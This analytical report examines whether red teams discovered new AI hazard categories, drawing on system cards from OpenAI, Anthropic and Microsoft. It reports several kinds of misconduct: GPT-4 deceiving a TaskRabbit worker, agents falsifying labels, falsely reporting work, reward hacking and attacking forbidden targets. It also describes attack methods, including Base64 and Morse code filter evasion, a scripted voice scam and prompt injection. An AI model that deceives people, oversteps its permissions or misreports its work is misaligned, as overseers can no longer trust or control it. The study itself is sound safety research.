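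For hallucinations, OpenAI relied on automated tests, human ratings and real conversations that users had flagged as false. Its weapons and cybersecurity testers encountered invented facts, so this category could also reasonably be classed as "confirmed".

### Buying chemicals through a chain of tools

"Interactions with other systems" is the hardest risk area to classify. One red teamer connected GPT-4 to five tools: a search of scientific papers, a molecule lookup, a web search, a planner that proposed modified compounds, and a tool that checked whether a supplier sold them. The red teamer named a leukaemia drug and asked the system to find a similar compound, alter it enough to avoid existing patents, and buy it. The system found alternatives that were for sale.

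OpenAI notes that the drug was benign but that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds. The tester then ordered one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the supplier knew of the tester's university affiliation or had made a mistake.

Of the twelve risk areas, "Interactions with other systems" looks most like a discovery by red teamers. OpenAI recruited chemists, but its list of red teamers' fields doesn't include connecting models to tools. The GPT-4 system card cites four papers on tool use, but they cover how to build such systems, not what someone might do with them. It credits the demonstration of the risk to a red teamer.

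The system card doesn't credit the heading to a red teamer, though. Much of the section is instead about feedback loops between AI systems, people and institutions, and researchers had written about several of these before the campaign. OpenAI may have planned the section and then used the chemistry example to illustrate it. "Extended" seems the best fit, because the tester took a known hazard, help with dangerous chemicals, and showed a new way for it to occur.

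OpenAI never says who proposed this risk area, so a sceptic who assumes that the heading did not grow out of the demonstration could call the row "untraceable". A more generous reader could assume that it did and call the row "originated", on the grounds that nobody had yet described a chatbot that looks for chemicals to buy.

In the company's 2024 white paper, Ahmad and colleagues list "Tool Use" as a separate area for red teamers to test and mention purchases as an example. The chemistry finding may well have entered later briefs in this way, but they don't say so.

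### Identifying people with outside data

OpenAI reports that GPT-4, when combined with outside data, could help someone try to identify private individuals. For instance, the model could work out where a school was or which area a phone number came from. It could also link a Rutgers University email address to a phone number with a New Jersey area code, and explain that it made the connection through the university's location. Each step is harmless by itself, but together they could help a stalker narrow down who someone is.

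The privacy section never mentions red teamers. But the card's introduction describes OpenAI's work with outside experts and then reports, as its first finding "through this analysis", that GPT-4 could be used to try to identify private individuals when combined with outside data. Either outside testers or OpenAI's staff may have made this finding.

If a red teamer did notice it, the outcome for privacy would rise from "other origin" to "extended", since no privacy specialists appear among the recruited fields. It wouldn't reach "originated", because the DeepMind list already separated correctly inferring private information from leaking it, and working out a person's identity from scattered clues is close to the former. Even if inferring a fact about a known person differs from identifying an unknown one, OpenAI didn't create a category for identification. It kept the finding under privacy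 and used the usual privacy measures, such as training the model to refuse these requests and monitoring for them.

### A negative result on power-seeking

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, early access to GPT-4 to assess power-seeking, so the hazard was part of ARC's assignment from the start. ARC connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC investigated whether this system, with a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included conducting a phishing attack on a particular person and installing a language model on a new server.

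ARC found the model ineffective at replicating on its own. This result was preliminary, because ARC had no access to the final version and couldn't fine-tune the versions it tested. The closest outcome for this row is still "other origin" rather than "confirmed", because the idea came from research and the testers mostly failed to produce the behaviour.

During a test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. A reader who considers this a risky emergent behaviour could change the row to "confirmed", but both counts would stay the same because ARC was looking for this general kind of behaviour.

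### The Base64 finding

The best example of an unanticipated finding from GPT-4's red teaming involves Base64 and falls outside the twelve sections. Base64 is a standard way of writing data with 64 ordinary characters, mostly letters and digits. For example, "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". Base64 can hide text from a casual reader or a simple keyword filter, but it doesn't keep the text secret because anyone can decode it without a key.

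According to Ahmad and colleagues, red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats like Base64. OpenAI then invested in further evaluations of whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it.

Ahmad and colleagues don't say what harm they had in mind. A user might encode a forbidden request in Base64 to get it past a filter, which would make the encoding an attack technique. Or two AI systems might exchange messages that their human supervisors can't easily read, which is closer to a separate hazard. In the follow-up evaluations, one model encoded and another decoded, so OpenAI was probably thinking at least partly about messages between models.

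The case for crediting the testers with the Base64 finding is fairly strong, because Ahmad and colleagues report both what the testers found and what OpenAI did next. None of the fields that OpenAI recruited for obviously covers the finding, except perhaps cybersecurity. It is unclear whether anyone had already published it. But the testers discovered something the model could do, and OpenAI didn't turn it into a named kind of harm. If OpenAI had added a heading such as "hidden communication between models", the Base64 finding would be the leading candidate for a category that red teamers originated.

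The card does mention a similar trick. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests in Morse code that it refused in English, and passed them to DALL·E 3. It thanks Shane Jones, a software engineer, for first identifying the behaviour publicly. OpenAI must have added this passage later, because the card came out before DALL·E 3. It placed the passage in its discussion of refusals and jailbreaks, separate from the twelve risks, which suggests it regarded encoded text as a way around safeguards.

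### Strict and lenient counts

Of the twelve areas, none is classified as "originated", one as "extended", five as "confirmed", six as "other origin" and none as "untraceable". The strict count is therefore 0 out of 12, and the lenient count is 1 out of 12. Both counts are based on the classifications in the table above, as OpenAI gives no such tally in the card or the white paper.

| Change in classification | Strict count | Lenient count |
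| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Interactions becomes "originated" | 1 | 1 |
| Interactions becomes "untraceable" | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy becomes "extended" | 0 | 2 |
| Privacy and weapons both become "extended" | 0 | 3 |

The change to weapons would rest on the model's feedback on users' plans, which OpenAI credits to red teamers.

The strict count is the more reliable of the two because omissions by OpenAI could hardly raise it above 1. It excludes any hazard that was already in print, which rules out every heading except interactions with other systems, a subject that earlier publications cover only in part. OpenAI may have left out suggestions that testers made, and perhaps an economist on the red team argued for the section on economic impacts, but that category still wouldn't count as "originated".

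Missing credit for testers matters more for the lenient count. If a tester persuaded OpenAI to include a published hazard it had overlooked, the row should be marked "extended", but the card would look the same either way. This is most plausible for privacy and hallucinations, which don't match any field OpenAI recruited for, and less plausible for economic impacts and overreliance, where OpenAI had recruited people who study closely related subjects.

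### Discoveries below the level of a heading

One objection is that these counts depend on OpenAI's headings. OpenAI says in a footnote that its list isn't intended as an "optimal, hierarchical taxonomy" and that the categories overlap, with bias, misinformation and harmful content often too intertwined to separate cleanly. A broad heading such as "weapons proliferation" could cover several discoveries that a count of headings would miss.

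The card partly supports this objection. Besides the chemistry demonstration, at least two findings that OpenAI credits to red teamers seem to go beyond the hazards on earlier lists.

The clearer case is feedback on a user's plans for a weapon. OpenAI wanted to learn whether GPT-4 could give people the information needed to develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Red teamers noted that someone might also benefit from asking the model to criticize their plan for acquiring materials. This is a different kind of help, since a person can have all the facts and still have a bad plan. This finding could justify calling the weapons row "extended".

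In the other example, testers found that GPT-4 could write propaganda favouring autocratic governments in several languages, and that it was especially good at following subtle hints about what the user wanted to hear. OpenAI calls these results preliminary and says more testing is needed to learn whether the choice of language matters. The evidence for a new failure is therefore weaker here, and propaganda was already a known concern.

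The card also describes a hazard that OpenAI calls novel. If several banks consult GPT-4 about risks in the economy, they may all make similar decisions and create a new danger to the financial system. OpenAI neither cites a source for this idea nor says who thought of it, so its origin can't be traced from the card. An outside economist could have raised it, or a member of staff could have written it while drafting the section.

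The other difficulty is that the card leaves findings out. OpenAI calls its examples "cherry picked" and the document "not comprehensive". The twelve sections omit at least one finding that OpenAI considered important enough to follow up, the Base64 finding, which appears in the white paper twenty months later. There may be others that OpenAI has never published.

The objection therefore refutes any claim that GPT-4's red teamers discovered almost nothing, but it is weaker evidence that they originated categories. The findings on weapons plans and propaganda each extended a subject that OpenAI had hired people to study, and Base64 never became a category.

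### Earlier research that already probed models

Another objection is that the table lists earlier publications as a separate source from red teaming, even though some of them report adversarial probing of language models.

Privacy is the best example. Carlini and colleagues attacked a language model to make it reproduce memorised text, including personal information. Two of Carlini's co-authors, Ariel Herbert-Voss and Tom Brown, also co-wrote OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3. OpenAI would probably have called the same attack red teaming if it had commissioned it as part of a pre-release campaign.

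Three other rows have similar origins. *RealToxicityPrompts* was designed to provoke toxic text. On disinformation, OpenAI cites *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), by Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues, for the finding that GPT-3 could perform tasks useful for changing the narrative on a topic. OpenAI uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions it describes as adversarial, to measure how often GPT-4 states falsehoods.

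Some people worked on both the earlier research and the red teaming, as one would expect from a company that chose testers for their earlier research. OpenAI thanks Andrew Lohn, *RealToxicityPrompts* co-author Maarten Sap and GPT-3 paper co-author Melanie Subbiah as GPT-4 red teamers. OpenAI doesn't say who tested what, but if Lohn tested GPT-4 for disinformation, he was confirming in a newer model a hazard he had helped to document in 2021.

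The overlap doesn't change the counts, which concern only what GPT-4's own red team originated, but it limits what a strict count of zero can show. Probing may be a good way to discover hazards even if GPT-4's red team originated none, because academics may make most of the discoveries on earlier models, years before a developer recruits a red team. By the time OpenAI tested GPT-4, papers may already have described the hazards that were easiest to find by prompting a language model.

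This explanation works better for some areas than for others. OpenAI was already writing about misuse for disinformation when it released GPT-2 in 2019, so the 2021 tests of GPT-3 look more like confirmation than discovery. Omohundro published his argument about power-seeking in 2008, ten years before OpenAI's first GPT model. Acceleration concerns how rival companies and governments respond to a release, so a tester could not have found it by prompting GPT-4.

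## Hazards that developers say their red teams discovered

A developer's own examples of discovery are easier to assess than the headings in a system card, because the developer has already credited the red team. In OpenAI's November 2024 white paper, Ahmad and colleagues give one example of "Discovery of novel risks". GPT-4o, which can listen and speak, sometimes answered people in an imitation of their own voice without being asked.

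Companies usually pick examples that make their point well, so this is a sensible place to look for any category that OpenAI's red teamers had originated by late 2024.

### The GPT-4o campaign

From early March to late June 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. Their fields included most of those OpenAI had recruited from for GPT-4, and several relevant to a model that speaks, such as biometrics, persuasion and linguistics.

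| Phase | Red teamers | Version of the model | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, with audio and text as input and output | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, which also accepted images | Single and longer exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, which also produced images | Longer exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the voice mode of the iPhone app | Longer exchanges in real time |

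The phases add up to 170 places, so some people probably worked in more than one.

OpenAI asked the testers to explore what the model could do, assess new risks and stress-test the safeguards, especially where speech was involved. It lists the subjects they covered, including bias, private information, identifying people, copyright, "fraudulent behavior and impersonation", and "emotional perception and anthropomorphism risks" (anthropomorphism means treating the model as if it were human). OpenAI doesn't say whether it gave testers this list at the start or compiled it afterwards. If it compiled the list afterwards, the testers may have added some of the subjects.

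OpenAI probably had at least a partial list beforehand. In the PDF of the system card, OpenAI says it prepared for release by identifying potential risks of speech models and having experts look for "additional novel risks". The web version leaves out the first step but keeps the word "additional", which makes little sense unless somebody had already written some risks down.

### Voice cloning and unprompted imitation

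The system card has a heading called "unauthorized voice generation", which covers two different hazards.

One is deliberate cloning, in which someone gives the model a recording of another person and asks it to speak in that voice, perhaps to trick the person's bank or family. OpenAI had known about this for some time. In late 2022 it developed Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample (*Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, 2024). When it previewed custom voices with a few partners in March 2024, one of its goals was to phase out voice-based authentication (*Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*). In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI calls the dangers of cloning "very similar" to those it had identified with Voice Engine.

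Voice cloning counts as "other origin" because OpenAI cites an article from August 2023, before the GPT-4o red-teaming campaign began, in which Mai and colleagues warn that people cannot reliably detect faked speech. OpenAI announced the Voice Engine preview on 29 March 2024, a few weeks after the campaign began, so the announcement can't show that the hazard was already in print. The testers covered impersonation, but OpenAI doesn't report that any of them got GPT-4o to clone a voice on request.

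The other hazard is unprompted imitation, where the model mistakenly imitates the user's voice. In a clip on the web version of the card, GPT-4o shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice resembling the red teamer's. OpenAI links some cases to short, often inaudible messages, which users may send by coughing or by using the app hands-free in a noisy car. Spoken conversations also have more turns than typed ones, and the turns are more often cut off or garbled.

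The red team probably made this finding. In the card, OpenAI says only that it saw the behaviour "during testing", which could mean testing by its own staff, but the clip involved a red teamer's voice, and Ahmad and colleagues explicitly credit red teaming. Neither document cites an earlier report of a model doing this, though that is only weak evidence that the hazard was new, because OpenAI wasn't trying to review the literature. Even if the brief mentioned impersonation, a tester would probably have thought of fraudsters and wouldn't have known to listen for the model's mistakes.

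The claim that red teamers originated a *category* is weaker, because OpenAI placed the behaviour under the same heading as cloning. The answer depends on whether one counts the specific behaviour or the whole category as the hazard.

| Hazard | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Deliberate voice cloning | Other origin |
| Unauthorized voice generation as a whole | Extended |
| Unprompted imitation as a separate hazard | Originated, if it was new and a shared evaluation counts as a category of its own |

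"Extended" seems the best fit, since the testers added a new kind of failure to a subject OpenAI already worried about. It is also unclear how harmful the failure is. OpenAI mentions fraud and false information in connection with cloning but names no particular harm from unprompted imitation. Ahmad and colleagues later include the example among findings that go beyond "explicitly harmful outputs", and explain that the assistant should keep to its preset voice for a better user experience. OpenAI's leading example of a novel risk is therefore partly a product fault, though a user might well find the imitation frightening.

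OpenAI responded to the fault by training GPT-4o to use only preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also built a separate classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and blocks the output if it doesn't match the chosen voice. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. The test clips included other preset voices, a variety of human voices, and cases where the model had used a voice from the prompt.

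In English conversations, the classifier caught every deviation (a recall of 1.0), and about 4% of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.96). Precision was 0.95 in other languages, and OpenAI warns that the system may cut off more of those conversations than necessary. Red teamers' multilingual examples had helped OpenAI notice that the classifier performed differently across languages. OpenAI ran these tests itself and doesn't say how many clips it used, but the results are good evidence that the company acted on what its red teamers found.

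### The card's other voice headings

Most of the card's other headings about voice clearly derive from earlier hazard categories. Several are image hazards of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images and that OpenAI released in September 2023, applied to sound with little change.

An "ungrounded inference" is a guess about a speaker that the audio can't support, such as how intelligent they are, while "sensitive trait attribution" is a guess that the audio might support, such as where their accent comes from.

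| Heading | Earlier version | What OpenAI credits to red teamers | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker identification | Identifying people in photos, GPT-4V | Nothing specific | Other origin |
| Unequal performance across accents | Unequal performance across race, gender and age in photos, GPT-4V | A range of voices that helped OpenAI build evaluations | Other origin |
| Ungrounded inference and sensitive trait attribution | The same two problems in photos, GPT-4V | A jailbreak that made an early version attribute a sensitive trait | Confirmed |
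| Disallowed content | OpenAI's rules for text | Nothing specific | Other origin |
| Erotic and violent speech | Erotic and violent text and images, GPT-4V | Nothing specific | Other origin |
| Copyrighted content | OpenAI's existing practice of refusing such requests | Unclear | Other origin |

Counting "unauthorized voice generation" as "extended" gives a strict count of 0 out of 7 and a lenient count of 1 out of 7. Treating unprompted imitation as an originated category would raise the strict count to 1. Some of the "other origin" rows might belong under "confirmed", because OpenAI says red-team data led to several of its evaluations but doesn't always say which. Moving those rows would not change either count.

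For disallowed content, OpenAI mostly reused old tests. It converted written prompts into speech and checked whether the model still refused. For accents, it tried 27 English voices from many countries. The model performed marginally worse with these than with OpenAI's preset voices, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI could have planned both tests without any red-team finding.

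In the card, OpenAI also describes smaller problems that it found through internal testing and red teaming. Red teamers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes spoke languages other than English with a non-native accent, which OpenAI says may raise concerns about bias. This could count as another "extended" hazard. OpenAI also reports anecdotal evidence that background noise and interruptions weakened the model's safeguards.

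The testers also got the model to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories. OpenAI already knew that its models could do this in text, but some testers worried that falsehoods would be more persuasive when spoken, especially with emotion. OpenAI points to its persuasion study, which surveyed more than 3,800 people about hypothetical party preferences. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans, and its live conversations 65% as much as conversations with humans. This only partly answers the testers' concern, because the study compared AI voices with human voices and didn't test whether the same falsehood is more persuasive in speech than in writing.

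### Earlier versions in GPT-4V

If GPT-4o inherited several categories from GPT-4V, red teamers might have originated them while testing GPT-4V. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) lists six areas where red teamers gave especially useful feedback: scientific proficiency, medical advice, stereotyping and ungrounded inferences, disinformation, hateful content and "visual vulnerabilities".

The testers made a real contribution on ungrounded inferences. They found that an early version often produced stereotypes when asked to choose between several options and explain its choice. When they showed it a picture of a woman and asked what advice it would give her, its advice was about body weight and body positivity. OpenAI used examples from the red-teaming campaigns to train the model to refuse requests for such inferences, and the model refused all such requests in OpenAI's internal tests.

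OpenAI writes that GPT-4V's red teamers "tested risks associated with ungrounded inferences", which suggests that it had named the problem before they began. It also cites studies of bias in facial analysis from as early as 2018. The red teamers therefore most likely confirmed an existing category here too, though it is unclear who first proposed the "ungrounded inferences" heading.

Before GPT-4V's general release, OpenAI gave access to more than 1,000 alpha testers as well as red teamers. It studied samples of the alpha testers' prompts to learn how people used the model to identify individuals, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs. OpenAI says a detailed breakdown "exposed various risk surfaces", including treatment recommendations and several privacy concerns.

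Blind and low-vision people were also trying the model, through the app Be My Eyes. They repeatedly asked it to describe the faces of people they met, which made OpenAI weigh the privacy risk against a clear benefit. An outsider therefore can't assume that "person identification" in the card came from a red team, even if OpenAI learned something new about it during testing.

Among the GPT-4V headings, there is the strongest case that "Visual vulnerabilities" originated with red teamers. The red teamers showed the model several state flags and asked which state to move to. It favoured whichever flag came first, even when they reversed the order. OpenAI credits red teaming with finding this kind of limitation, and the heading has no obvious counterpart among the twelve risk areas for GPT-4.

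But the heading describes a way the model is unreliable, not a kind of harm. The same weakness could lead to a bad choice of holiday or a dangerous medical decision. It is probably best to treat the flag example as a finding. A reader who counts bad advice as the hazard could call the example "extended", since DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy already included false or misleading information.

### Emotional attachment to GPT-4o

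The GPT-4o system card also discusses emotional reliance, which OpenAI later made a category in its policies. In early testing, OpenAI noticed people using language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The red team seems to deserve credit for spotting an important hazard early.

There are several reasons to doubt that OpenAI's red teamers discovered this hazard. Anthropomorphism was on the list of subjects they covered. OpenAI attributes the observation to both red teaming and "internal user testing", without saying who used the words it quotes. OpenAI also cites a 2023 study by Pentina and colleagues on people's relationships with Replika, a social chatbot. DeepMind had already warned in its 2021 taxonomy about people relying too much on systems that seem human.

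The red teamers are best described as confirming this hazard, though only weakly. OpenAI says the examples appear benign and that it needs to study how the effects develop over longer periods. Attachment can take months to develop, and a tester who spends a few hours trying to make the model misbehave is unlikely to come to depend on it. The evidence also came from what people said to GPT-4o, not from harmful output by the model.

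### Gaps in DALL·E 3

According to Ahmad and colleagues, open-ended red teaming of DALL·E 3 uncovered gaps involving images that could spread misinformation, jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit content, and pictures of self-harm.

These look more like gaps in OpenAI's safeguards than in its list of harms. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT* calls them "gaps in coverage for our safety systems" that appeared with the model's new capabilities, and credits early users as well as expert red teamers with finding them. OpenAI already had defences against sexual content, as the visual synonyms in DALL·E 2 showed, and misleading images were among its priorities for the DALL·E 3 red teaming campaign. On its announcement page, OpenAI also says red teamers informed its work "in areas like propaganda and misinformation".

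Misinformation and sexual content are therefore "confirmed". Self-harm could be "extended" if OpenAI hadn't put it in the brief, but the instructions aren't public.

Although OpenAI calls the campaign open-ended, its findings fell under three familiar subjects. The testers may have been experts in those subjects, these may have been the model's worst problems, or OpenAI may have sorted unfamiliar findings under familiar names. The published account isn't detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

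The red teamers' findings were useful even though the kinds of harm weren't new. OpenAI took their prompts from selected areas and had GPT-4 write many more like them. The larger set became a test the company could run repeatedly to check whether the language model in front of DALL·E 3 refused or sufficiently rewrote requests that broke OpenAI's policy.

### Microsoft's claim to define new harms

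Microsoft makes a broader claim. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe more than 80 operations by the company's AI red team, covering over 100 products. They write that the team explores unfamiliar capabilities, "helping to define novel harm categories" and building new ways to measure them.

Their argument is good. A benchmark measures harms that somebody has already thought of, so it can't reveal new harms that a capability might make possible. A person who tries the capability might notice them. But to show that this happens, Bullwinkel and colleagues need an example of a category that their red team defined.

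In one example, the red team suspected that the latest language models might be more persuasive than earlier chatbots and wanted to know whether a scammer could use one. They wrote a prompt that assured the model nobody would be harmed and described several persuasion tactics. They then connected the model to one program that turned its text into natural-sounding speech and another that turned the victim's speech into text. The resulting system could hold a spoken conversation and try to talk someone into a scam.

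The scam demonstration didn't reveal a new hazard category. DeepMind had listed fraud and impersonation scams in 2021, and the Microsoft team chose the scamming objective before it built the system, so "confirmed" fits best. "Extended" could be argued if a fully automated phone scam is a new kind of failure, but the evidence for that is limited because Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a proof of concept and give no success rate with real people.

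None of the paper's other four case studies is a clearer example of a red team discovering a hazard. One uses text inside an image to get past a model's safeguards, which is an attack technique. Another tests an image generator for gender stereotypes, and a third finds a server vulnerability that the paper describes as known.

The remaining case study, on chatbots that talk to people in distress, fits the claim better. The team tested conversations with users who had lost someone or expressed an intention to harm themselves. It is working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines that separate acceptable replies from risky ones and describe how each kind could affect the user. The red team is helping to define a category by deciding what belongs in it, which is valuable but different from discovering that chatbots could harm distressed people.

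Microsoft's method also makes a typical operation less likely to discover new hazard categories. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the possible impacts of an attack and working backwards to ways of causing them. This is a sensible way to find problems that matter to a product's users, but it requires someone to name the harm before the attack begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the case studies to illustrate several lessons about red teaming, so the team may have defined new categories that the paper doesn't describe.

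### Why new modalities favour discovery

Red teamers probably have their best chance of finding a new hazard when a model gains a modality (a kind of input or output, such as text, sound or pictures), because the published lists of hazards are least complete for new modalities. DeepMind's list, for example, leaves out models that combine language with images.

A related reason, according to Ahmad and colleagues, is that developers may have no reliable benchmark for a new kind of system and too little experience to know what a good one would measure. They cite tools for editing part of an image and the ability to run code as other changes that made outside testers valuable.

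OpenAI converted many of its written tests into speech for GPT-4o, but it normally scored only the words in the model's reply. A reply in the user's own voice could pass such a test if its words were harmless, though someone listening would notice the voice at once.

OpenAI says it found no risks in GPT-4o's text and vision beyond those in its cards for GPT-4 and GPT-4V, while the unprompted imitation and the accent problem both arose in speech. This is to be expected if new hazards are easier to find in new modalities. But OpenAI concentrated on speech, so that focus may explain some of the difference.

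New modalities also create new ways to elicit known harms. When OpenAI prepared GPT-4V, it tested whether a picture of a knife could replace the word "kill" in a forbidden request, and whether a screenshot of a jailbreak would work when the typed version didn't. So even in a new modality, where red teams are more likely to discover new hazards, much of what looks new won't be a new hazard category.

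The advantage is also temporary. OpenAI has now reported that a speech model can imitate its user without being prompted, so any company building such a model can ask its red team to check for this. Red teams that find it later will be confirming a known hazard.

### Why chosen examples don't give a rate

Developers decide which examples to publish, so a tally of these cases can't show that red teams rarely originate categories, or that they do so about once per new modality. Ahmad and colleagues say that companies may disclose "select examples from red teaming that influenced decision making", and OpenAI calls the risks in the GPT-4o card illustrative and non-exhaustive.

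If GPT-4o's testers had filed 2,000 reports, the white paper could contain the same example whether OpenAI's staff saw one new hazard among them or twenty. Calculating the rate of new hazards would require the full set of findings and the brief for each campaign, including campaigns that found nothing new.

Companies like to publicise impressive discoveries, which makes discovery look more common than it is. But they also have reasons to keep some discoveries private, which could make it look less common. Ahmad and colleagues warn that publishing a little-known way to produce harmful content could help people misuse the model, and the same concern might apply to an entirely new hazard.

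The examples the companies chose are better evidence of how strong the public case for discovery is. OpenAI chose unprompted imitation from several red-teaming campaigns, and it counts as "originated" only on a generous reading. Microsoft had more than 80 operations to draw on and illustrated its claim with scams. Unless the companies are withholding their best examples for security reasons, the ones they left out are probably no stronger.

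## Origins of the categories in system cards for AI agents

The hazards traced so far mostly concern what a model writes or says. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, on tasks that can run for hours. It can do harm even when nothing it writes is objectionable, for example by deleting the wrong files or making unauthorized purchases. If red teams are more likely to find new hazards when a model gains a modality, they might also be more likely to find them when it gains the ability to act.

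Two system cards from September 2026 allow a check: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released on 3 September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September. Both companies have since released newer models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November and GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. The hazards covered seem to have changed little, however. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's newer card on cyber capability, biological and chemical threats, AI self-improvement and awareness of being tested, each of which at least one of the companies had already covered in September.

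OpenAI's summary of Astra's safety, *Safety overview* (2026), mentions automated red teaming as a way to validate improvements against jailbreaks, and human red teaming as a source of difficult test requests. It doesn't mention the discovery of novel risks, which OpenAI had put first in its 2024 white paper on red teaming.

### Nine hazards and their earlier sources

The table covers the main hazards that matter for agents and leaves out headings inherited from chatbots, such as hallucinations and hateful content.

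| Hazard | Earliest clear publication | What the companies report about testing | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Anthropic tested for capability levels it had defined in advance | Other origin |
| Cyber capability | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | OpenAI compared Astra with a threshold in its safety framework | Other origin |
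| Automated AI research | Good, 1965 | Anthropic checked whether AI had doubled its pace of development | Other origin |
| Prompt injection | Goodside and Willison, 2022 | Gray Swan's attacks sometimes succeeded against Astra | Confirmed |
| Reward hacking | Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016 | OpenAI's own monitor flagged it in simulated coding work | Other origin |
| Deception | Bostrom, 2014 | Apollo Research saw Astra falsify data labels | Confirmed |
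| Acting beyond authorised scope | Ruan and colleagues, 2023 | The UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack forbidden targets in simulations | Confirmed |
| Awareness of being tested | Bostrom, 2014 | Apollo Research found frequent signs of it in Astra's reasoning | Confirmed |
| Unrequested contact between agents | Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI built tests after an incident | Other origin |

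The strict and lenient counts are both 0 out of 9. OpenAI also assesses whether Astra could evade human oversight, a danger that writers on deceptive AI had described years earlier.

The oldest idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Anthropic looks for a more modest effect, a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development that it can attribute to AI, and didn't find one for Opus 5.5.

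Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses two of the categories. He warned that an AI with harmful goals might behave well during testing, then act on those goals once it was strong enough to get away with it. *Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) brought this concern closer to current systems by examining whether a language model could work out that it was being tested.

The table traces the category of acting beyond authorised scope to Ruan and colleagues' work on ToolEmu, which simulates tools to test how an agent handles vague instructions. An agent might guess at a missing detail and take a risky action that the user never approved. An earlier date is also defensible, because Amodei, Olah and colleagues discussed harmful side effects in 2016.

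The "deception" heading is broad enough to include a behavior discovered more recently. Bostrom had a scheming AI in mind, while OpenAI's coding test checks for false reports of finished work, such as a claim to have checked a program that the model never ran. Someone who had read only Bostrom might not have looked for that. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, reported that it had probed a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and found that the model often claimed to have taken actions it never took. OpenAI doesn't explain where its test came from. If the test grew out of that report, outside testers extended the category, but they did so more than a year before Astra.

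Headings at this level also change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, lists "Blocker Deception" in its contents where "Coding Deception" had been a month earlier. A count of these smaller headings would differ depending on the month.

### The first accounts of prompt injection and reward hacking

Outsiders publicised prompt injection in September 2022. Riley Goodside, who was experimenting with GPT-3, posted examples in which text supplied by a user made the model abandon its instructions. For instance, when told to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to write something else, the model would follow that instruction instead. The programmer Simon Willison named the problem the next day, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

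In Goodside's examples, the user typed the text. Agents face a more serious version of the attack, in which a stranger hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads while working for someone else. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023) and demonstrated it on real products. Their work and Goodside's was very close to red teaming, but no developer had recruited them to do it.

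A hazard may also be discovered before anyone publishes it. Preamble, an AI security company, says it found prompt injection in May 2022 and reported it privately to OpenAI. If so, the people publicly credited with the discovery found it after Preamble did. If a red teamer made a similar private report, the system cards would not show it.

Prompt injection fits the definition of an attack technique better than that of a hazard, because the hidden instructions are a means to theft, damage or fraud. The table includes it because both companies report on it separately. OpenAI had Gray Swan, which builds automated red-teaming tools, try 1,810 selected attacks on Astra. The estimated success rate with 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan looked for the resulting harms, such as stolen data and unauthorised payments. Removing prompt injection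 from the table would leave both counts at 0 out of 8.

The reward hacking category came out of ordinary research on training. Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed it as one of five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess and learns to close its eyes. Later that year, OpenAI described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more than finishing the race.

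The people who trained the boat weren't trying to make it misbehave. Reward hacking tends to appear by itself when a system is rewarded for a score, so developers are likely to see it during training, well before a red team sees the model. By contrast, developers may not notice that a model will help with weapons until somebody asks it to.

### Tests modelled on incidents

Several of the newest tests in the Astra card come from incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting difficult problems from a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. An agent proves it has solved a problem by retrieving a secret string called the flag.

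OpenAI later took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test system, which the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. OpenAI warns that two planted services in one kind of exercise are limited evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere.

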